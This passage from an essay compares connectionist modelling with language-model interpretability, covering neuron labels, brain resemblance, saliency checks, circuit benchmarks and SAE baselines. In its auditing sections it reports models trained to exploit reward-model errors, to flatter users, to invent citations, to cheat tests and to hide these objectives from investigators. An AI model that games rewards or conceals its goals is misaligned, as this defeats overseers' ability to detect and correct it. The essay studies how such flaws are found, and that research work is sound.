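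A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then tested what the descriptions could predict. A judge given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But a vague description such as "places in the American West" would probably also separate passages about Colorado from random ones.

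Their other tests are harder to pass. They removed a neuron and substituted the activity they predicted from its description for each word. When the neuron's actual activity was strong, this recovered 73% of the recoverable performance. Unlike the usual scores for SAE features, this test connects the description to the model's output. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words or word fragments.

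Tigges and colleagues also found that they could ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

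The Goodfire model is also less sparse than its headline figure of 7.8%. It sends each word to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, and has one further group that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that group, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. None of this tests whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai has promised to study separately. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation that required hundreds of thousands of neurons for each word would be very hard to use.

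### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Earlier work labelled a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, considers the neuron's output instead. Each neuron adds a single fixed direction to the residual stream, and only the amount and sign change from one input to the next. A neuron could therefore respond to many unrelated inputs and still contribute along the same direction each time.

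One example is a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model toward outputting "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the inputs would think the neuron mixed computer security with the Bible. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

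Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers, where it kept roughly the same meaning in most cases. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

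The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be right about the same network. Cammarata asks whether the situations that activate a neuron belong together, and the "John" neuron might fail that test. Shone and Dunlap ask whether a neuron's contribution is coherent at a given moment, and the "John" neuron passes that test. An explanation of how the model recalls the Gospel's author has to answer both questions, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain why it was active.

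Their evidence is closer to what the network does, since it concerns the output and includes interventions. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons also detected harmful text, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

Labels for neurons still have to hold outside the text that researchers used to write them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out partly to anticipate problems that had not yet appeared, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Elman's "zog" was a small test of this kind, because the word was not in the network's training data. An equivalent test for a neuron labelled "Titanic" would be to predict its activity and its effect on the output for kinds of text that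 nobody had looked at when choosing the label.

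## Plausibility as evidence

People often accept an explanation because it seems plausible, but "plausible" means different things in the two fields. PDP modellers called a network plausible when it resembled the brain, while interpretability researchers call an explanation plausible when it makes sense to its reader.

### Resembling the brain

A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, yet people recognise a familiar word in about half a second. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, and must do most of its work in parallel, as PDP networks do. Because each piece of knowledge in a PDP network depends on many weights, a network that loses a few units usually gets slightly worse instead of failing completely.

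These similarities were a reason to try networks instead of conventional programs, but they could not show which network was right. The 1989 and 1996 reading networks were equally parallel, but the 1989 network was bad at reading invented words. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in 1986 that the brain's influence added to the appeal of their models, but that they valued the models mainly for psychological and computational reasons.

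Smolensky noted in 1988 that the terms and diagrams in most connectionist papers made the models look like networks of neurons, and advised against reading them that way. In Smolensky's account, each unit stands for a feature finer than the concepts people consciously use. A pattern over many units represents "coffee", which a traditional program might represent with a single symbol. Smolensky therefore placed the models between neurons and symbols, and for the time being closer to symbols. Smolensky saw "serious gaps" between the models and what neuroscientists knew about neurons, but expected them to inspire better models.

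Under this position, differences between a model's units and real neurons don't count against the model. But if a unit is not meant to be a neuron, a likeness between the two is also weak evidence for the model.

### Units that looked like neurons

The most impressive likeness came from David Zipser, who worked on networks in San Diego, and the neuroscientist Richard Andersen. They studied how the brain works out where an object is. The eye supplies only the position of the object's image on the retina, so the brain also has to know where the eyes are pointing:

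position relative to the head = position on the retina + direction of gaze

If a monkey's eyes point 20° to the left and an object appears 20° to the right of its gaze, the object is straight ahead.

Andersen had recorded neurons in area 7a, part of the monkey's parietal cortex. Each neuron responded to objects whose image fell on a particular region of the retina. This region stayed the same when the eyes moved, but the strength of the response changed with the direction of gaze. In 78% of the neurons, total activity formed roughly a tilted plane when plotted against horizontal and vertical eye position. No single neuron gave the object's position relative to the head, so that information had to be spread over many neurons.

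*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes a network with 100 input units for the retina, four for eye position and a layer of hidden units. Andersen and Zipser trained it by backpropagation to output a stimulus's position relative to the head. After training, the hidden units behaved much like neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. Each responded to a fixed region of the retina, with a strength that varied, usually linearly, with horizontal and vertical eye position. Zipser later recalled that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for the behavior of about half the neurons in the area, which nobody had expected.

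This is much better evidence than a general resemblance, because the modellers compared measured properties that they had not trained the hidden units to have. But some of the match may have little to do with learning. Andersen and Zipser traced the effect of eye position to the S-shaped curve that turns a unit's total input into its activation. Suppose a unit's input is −4 at rest, a visual stimulus adds 2, and looking left adds another 2:

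| Gaze | Activation without stimulus | Activation with stimulus | Response to stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Left | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The same stimulus produces almost four times the response when the eyes point left, even though the unit only adds up its inputs. Units with random weights should show this effect too. Their responses should also often form a roughly tilted plane, because the four eye-position inputs rose or fell steadily with eye position. The untrained network is therefore an important null control. Andersen and Zipser did look at its responses to different parts of the retina, and found that the most complex patterns in real neurons resembled those of the untrained network and seldom appeared in the trained one.

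They also needed several versions of the network to cover the variety of neurons. The neurons with planar responses differed in how their background activity, without a stimulus, changed with eye position:

| Background activity | Share of planar neurons | Version of the network that resembled them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in step with the response | 28% | Thresholds set by training |
| Hardly changed | 48% | Thresholds fixed in advance |
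| Changed in other ways | 24% | A different code for the output |

Andersen and Zipser took this to suggest that about half the neurons receive inhibition that learning does not adjust, and that the area might produce two kinds of output. Both hypotheses would need testing on new recordings. No version of the model produced the peaked responses of another 22% of the neurons, and they thought these neurons might have a different function.

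Zipser also recalled that the task had not required a hidden layer. He chose to include one, so the task alone does not explain why the brain would have neurons like the hidden units. Andersen and Zipser called their comparison qualitative and said that such networks could not be literal models of the brain. They hoped instead to learn what kinds of code a parallel network might use. As a further test, they suggested training a network on a matching task that monkeys had performed and checking whether its hidden units resembled neurons in the visual area V4.

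### Could a brain learn by backpropagation?

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had co-written a chapter on the cerebral cortex for the PDP volumes. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989), he complained that most of the new networks were unrealistic in important respects. His main objection was to backpropagation. For the brain to use it, the errors that correct hidden units would have to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output, which Crick thought very unlikely. A single unit in these networks could also excite some units and inhibit others, which no neuron in the cortex was known to do.

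Course slides by Ajemian (2019) list further, now-standard objections. For example, the error has to pass through connections with the same weights as the connections that carried the original signal, something must synchronize the forward and backward passes, and the cortex has no obvious teaching signal. Crick, who did not reject the whole approach, said in an interview that parallel distributed processing was more brain-like than an ordinary computer, but that nobody could be sure in advance that it would prove useful.

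A network could still end up like a brain after learning in an unrealistic way. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, trained a network on the area 7a problem by reinforcement learning, which needs only a signal of how well the network did. The trained network behaved much like the earlier network and the recorded neurons. This answers Crick's objection for area 7a, because the likeness does not depend on backpropagation. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the likeness how the monkey's brain learned.

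The philosopher István Berkeley concluded that biological plausibility could not justify models trained by backpropagation, although philosophers often cited it. His *Connectionism Reconsidered* compares these models to a pocket calculator that multiplies by repeated halving and doubling. To multiply 13 by 12, the calculator halves 13, ignoring remainders, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubles 12 to get 12, 24, 48 and 96. It then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones, which gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The answer is right, but studying the calculator would not reveal how children multiply at school.

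Berkeley nevertheless saw a use for such networks. Evolution works with whatever is available and often produces clumsy solutions, whereas scientists have learned to prefer elegant ones. Training does not favor elegant solutions, so it might find some that a scientist would never think of. If every network that learns a task detects the same property of the input, researchers can test whether people detect it too. But, as Coltheart argued, training need not find the solution that people use, so researchers still need to run those experiments on people.

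### The dispute over grid cells

A more recent case has been tested far more thoroughly. In 2005, neuroscientists discovered grid cells in rats. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells seem to help an animal track its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. From 2018, several teams trained networks to do path integration and found hidden units with grid-like patterns. If the task alone produced grids, that might explain why brains have them.

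In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated room 2.2 metres wide. Few had grid-like units, even though a single unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count as having them.

The outcome depended on how the network had to report its position. Grids did not form when the network gave coordinates, or when each output unit was most active at one place and gradually less active further away, roughly like the brain's place cells. They appeared when each output unit also had a ring of suppressed activity around its preferred place. Hidden units can reproduce this shape most efficiently with patterns that repeat at a certain distance, and the width of the shape determined the spacing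 of the grid. Real place cells do not have this ring. They also respond to areas of different sizes, and often to several areas each. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output units vary in the same way, the grids disappeared.

The results also depended on chance. Of 1,086 runs with a closely related output shape, only one produced better grids than the most successful shape did, and two more runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did not.

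In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defend the networks. They state that grids require both the suppressed ring and hidden activity that cannot fall below zero, and they give a mathematical theory of why. Three quite different designs produced hexagonal grids under these conditions. They do not intend backpropagation as a description of how grid cells develop in the brain. Their claim is narrower than the claim that path integration naturally leads to grids, and it is easier to defend.

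The critics replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). By their account, the networks' builders had argued that the grids survived changes in the width of the output shape, but had tried only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. The grids were still fragile over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres. The builders had also released a network that formed lattices without the suppressed ring, but these lattices were square. They vanished when the critics randomly switched off fewer units during training, although the network still tracked its position well.

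Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, do not think sensitivity to settings disqualifies the models, since the brain might use the right settings. They take the unrealistic shape of the outputs more seriously. But they also give path integration more credit than the critics did. Neighbouring grid cells in the brain form groups whose lattices all point the same way. Models that only have to represent position produce lattices at two angles 30° apart, and adding path integration aligns them. Newer models that combine path integration with a stricter requirement to distinguish places also form several groups with different spacings, as the brain does and the earlier networks did not. Dorrell helped develop one of those models and so has an interest in this conclusion.

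The review also reports that some of the trained networks can do path integration without their grid cells. They seem to rely instead on units that respond to parallel bands across the room. In mice, by contrast, disrupting grid cells while leaving other position-sensitive cells intact impaired path integration. So the networks and the brain have units that look alike but apparently play different roles, and researchers could discover this only by testing each system without them.

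Scores for overall similarity can miss such differences. One study used the activity of trained networks to predict the activity of mouse neurons, and the predictions were almost as good as those made from other mice's neural activity. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this was partly because the networks' activity contained a greater variety of patterns for the regression to combine. Across designs, networks with more varied activity did predict the neurons better, and two other groups found the same relationship for vision in monkeys and hearing in people. These are only correlations, but they suggest a high score may reflect how varied a network's activity is more than how closely it resembles a brain.

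### Making sense to a reader

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. If the applicant also has a low income, explaining the rejection by that income would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that the postcode ends in 7 could be faithful even if everyone found it absurd.

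Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. They also argue against comparing the words an explanation highlights with those a person would highlight, because the model may have relied on something no person would consider. They want researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a simplified explanation will rarely match a model perfectly.

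Both kinds of plausibility can help researchers decide what to test next. If an explanation of why a model labelled a photograph "wolf" highlights the snow, a researcher can replace the snow with grass and see whether the label changes. But resemblance to the brain has one advantage as evidence, which is that other scientists can check it against recordings of neurons. Whether an explanation makes sense, by contrast, depends on what the reader already expects. People know how they would recognise a wolf, so they will tend to favour explanations in which the network does it the same way.

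### Image explanations and random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that visual judgement can be badly misleading. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another method, guided backpropagation, discards negative signals at each layer on the way back to the image, which gives cleaner pictures with sharp outlines.

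Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change too. The simple maps did change. The guided maps hardly changed until the random weights reached the layers closest to the image, and they kept showing a clear outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces similar pictures. The outline of a bird in a guided map comes mostly from the photograph, but a reader may conclude from it that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

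A second test used networks trained on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but not learn what a bird looks like. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task could explain some of these results. If each image contains one object on an empty background, even a faithful map may highlight the object both before and after the weights change. This weakens the case against particular methods, but researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks where the original and altered networks should rely on different parts of the image. A method that passes the test can still be unfaithful, because a map may change with the weights without showing what the network used. The same kind of control showed that automatic scores for sparse autoencoder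 features were often just as high for random networks as for trained ones.

### False explanations that people believe

Readers may not notice when a convincing explanation is wrong. In an experiment that Valdemar Danry and colleagues published in 2025, 589 people judged whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict with no explanation did.

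People found the explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, so careful reading gave them some protection. It would give them less protection against a false explanation of a neural network. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation given was "low income", the explanation would still be logical. A reader could discover that the model had used the postcode only by changing the postcode and running the model again.

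## Tests with known answers and practical uses

PDP modellers could never compare a model of reading with the true mechanism, because nobody knew how people read. Interpretability researchers can test their methods on a system whose workings they already know. They can also check whether an explanation helps with a practical task, such as finding a dangerous behaviour in a model or changing what it writes.

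### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience this way. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its 3,510 transistors up to the adders that do arithmetic and the registers that hold numbers. They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour.

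They lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is reserved for one game, but a neuropsychologist might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors", since one of each would make a perfect double dissociation. Suppose that, of the three start-up programs, only Donkey Kong's adds two numbers that require carrying a one. Damage to the carrying circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong, although any program that needs to carry uses the same circuit.

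Other methods recovered some true facts along with false ones:

- Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they singled out was directly involved in setting brightness.
- Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
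- When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but neither reveals much about how the chip computes.

Together, these results did not give the description an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the right circuit. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording could already record every transistor.

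A neuroscientist could fairly object that the experiments were crude, because starting a video game involves many operations at once and a good experimenter would try to isolate one. Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They call their use of the methods naive, warn against generalising from chips to brains, and suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain.

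Interpretability researchers can often compare inputs that differ in little except one feature, such as the names in the indirect-object sentences. They can also start with a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording worked without one, but could have searched for adders if they had known the chip might contain them. Their study is therefore a stronger warning against ablating units and labelling each by the task that fails than against testing whether a network uses a specific algorithm.

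### Planting a mechanism in a network

A chip is very different from a language model, so researchers also build neural networks with known mechanisms. Tracr, a tool published in 2023, compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The small compiled networks that exposed problems with faithfulness scores were of this kind. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that such networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting these properties.

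Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary-looking networks to contain a chosen circuit. They built on an existing method that matches parts of a network to steps of an algorithm. During training, the method swaps activity between runs, as in tests of causal abstraction, and corrects the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

This is not enough, because the network's other parts may also affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network's output is the sum of three parts:

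| Part | Activity | Activity when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (in the planned circuit) | 3x + 2 | 5 |
| B (outside it) | x | 1 |
| C (outside it) | −x | −1 |

The output is always right. Copying A's activity from a run on 5 also gives the correct result, 17 + 1 − 1 = 17. But copying B's activity from the same run changes the output from 5 to 9, even though B is not in the planned circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activity of parts outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output. They trained the networks until they passed both kinds of swap test every time on held-out inputs.

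The resulting benchmark has 86 networks: 85 carry out small programs, and one carries out a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of naturally trained networks. The planted answer is still slightly uncertain, because setting the activity of parts outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output. Training had not prevented those parts from making a constant contribution.

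Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, did best. Attribution patching, a faster method, estimates these effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Its simplest version did badly, but a version called integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC. With planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better than another method, subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between the two, partly because they relied on circuits that people had found by hand and that might themselves be wrong.

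### Does success carry over?

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested similar methods on both a planted circuit and naturally trained language models. For the planted indirect-object circuit, it measured how often a method ranked a true connection above a false one, where 0.5 is chance.

Natural models have no answer key, so there they relied on faithfulness:

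faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is a difference between logits, as in the original indirect-object study. To avoid favouring one size of circuit, they measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1, so a perfect result is 0. The table shows some results for the indirect-object task.

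| Method | Ranking of true connections in the planted network (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, activity from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

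Patching every connection came closest to GPT-2's behaviour but was worse than chance at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples for this method, which is very slow. Attribution patching with average activity found the planted circuit well but did much worse on GPT-2. The final test on GPT-2 replaced activity with activity from another input, which gave an advantage to methods that had used the same replacement to search for a circuit.

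The columns differ in both the network and the measure, so either could explain the disagreement. Scoring faithfulness on the planted network too would help separate the two. If a method scored highly on that network but still picked the wrong connections, a high score on a natural model would be weak evidence that the method had found the real circuit.

The average also gives little weight to the small circuits that people are most likely to study. It weights all sizes equally, so circuits with less than 5% of the connections account for only 5% of the score, while those with at least half of the connections account for half.

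A planted network is easier to interpret than a language model because it has one task, its mechanism is where the designers put it, and it lacks the backup heads and cancelling layers that complicate ablation elsewhere. But a method can fail on a planted network because of how researchers planted the mechanism, so Gupta and colleagues' claim that such a method will not give faithful results on the largest models seems too strong. They suspect that the simplest form of attribution patching failed because training to perfect accuracy had left their networks with unusually small gradients. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the same method was close to the best on the indirect-object task in three of four natural models.

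### Looking for a known variable

The second part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable, using the swaps described earlier for testing algorithms. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If researchers copy the activity that represents the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

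Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, which learns a direction for the variable, with ways of selecting from ready-made units. DAS did best overall. SAE features were generally no better than the individual numbers in the layer's activity. On a test of separating facts about cities in Google's Gemma 2 model, swaps worked as follows, averaged over layers:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
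|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75% | 57% | 62% |
| Individual numbers | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| SAE features | 64% | 49% | 53% |
| All of the activity | 48% | 49% | 45% |

DAS had an advantage because it was trained on the variable it was meant to find. The other methods used information about that variable only to choose among existing units.

No method found the carried digit reliably. Results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and the best layer in a Llama model reached 65%. Nobody built a carried digit into these models, so the methods may have missed it or it may not exist. The models may add numbers in some other way, or represent the digit non-linearly.

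*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which non-linear methods scored substantially higher on this part of the benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear methods miss but, as with other flexible maps, researchers first need to show that they fail on untrained networks. For finding circuits, combining several methods worked well, as did discarding components with unstable effects.

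### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and other people try to discover it. In a well-known 2025 game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, for instance, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

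Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. This was good evidence that an audit can work, but it only weakly supported any one tool. The fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. Each team could also attempt the audit only once, because afterwards its members knew the objective.

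In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

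The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time, ran the agent 16 times on each model and counted a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
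| Reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They depended on the helper model to generate many varied prompts, and without it their success rates were about the same as for chatting alone. SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of model. Tools that used internal activity helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

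In one case an SAE did provide a useful lead. A model trained on documents was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about those subjects. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used a helper model, so it did not need the SAE.

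Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents could fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A low success rate can therefore be due to the agent rather than the tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

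The game may be easier than a real audit for two reasons. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, whereas a flaw that develops over a whole training run may be more diffuse. The agent also had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. A null control would audit the original Llama and count how often the ten guesses matched a behaviour on the list by chance.

### Simple rivals to sparse autoencoders

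In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simple baselines, much as psychologists had compared the reading networks with word frequency.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. The first task was to detect whether a passage contained the concept, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second was to steer a model by changing its internal activity so that its answers included the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's question scores 0.

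| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activity on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. It beat SAE features at both tasks. Counting words, which does not use the network, detected concepts nearly as well as the best SAE feature. Good detection on this test is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents anything.

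Choosing a feature with labelled examples raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of their trouble with detection came from the labels on their features. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer, which is another sign that researchers can read a concept from activity that may not control the output.

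*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly defended SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. From each site, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed some filters. For several sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but still trailed prompting. One filter selected features that already seemed likely to affect the output, but removing it made little difference. Features with accurate labels therefore often do influence what the model writes.

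The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it had to steer towards different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so LoRA might have too. They had also kept only the best-matched features, while methods in AxBench had to steer towards whatever concept was on its list. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that a user could find one for any concept.

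*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published in 2025, tested SAEs by training probes on their features. These probes sometimes beat ordinary ones on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed to help find badly labelled data and misleading correlations, until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that although they had hoped SAEs would do better, promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard enough for a strong baseline.

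Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds not in the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

These comparisons favour supervised methods in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of harmful intent, while SAEs are meant to reveal things nobody thought to label. Auditing games test this kind of discovery more directly. So far, SAEs have seldom helped, although they did in the AI regulation case.

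### When usefulness and truth come apart

An explanation can be useful without being true. Suppose a probe labelled "harmful intent" detects anger instead. It may still work for months if people who write harmful requests tend to sound angry. Testing it on polite but harmful requests would expose the mistake, which is one reason to use new kinds of data, as Smith and colleagues did. Some useful methods involve no explanation. Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, and people can write prompts without knowing how a model works.

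A true description can also be of little use. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of their chip, which let them simulate every game but did not show what the parts were for. A full list of a language model's weights has the same limitation.

Some philosophers would choose how to divide up a network based on what is useful, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. This is sensible when the choice is between levels of description, because more than one can be correct. For example, engineers can correctly describe the same chip in terms of transistors or registers.

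It is less helpful when two explanations at the same level contradict each other. Suppose an auditor finds that a model flatters its users. One explanation is that the model learned flattery as a habit, and another is that it does whatever it believes its reward model will score highly. Both predict flattery today, and either may be good enough for someone who only wants to filter it out. But if the model comes to believe that reward models score insults highly, the first explanation predicts that it will keep flattering users, and the second predicts that it will insult them. Marks and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own model before the game began. The model exploited errors it had only read about, as well as those it had been trained to exploit.
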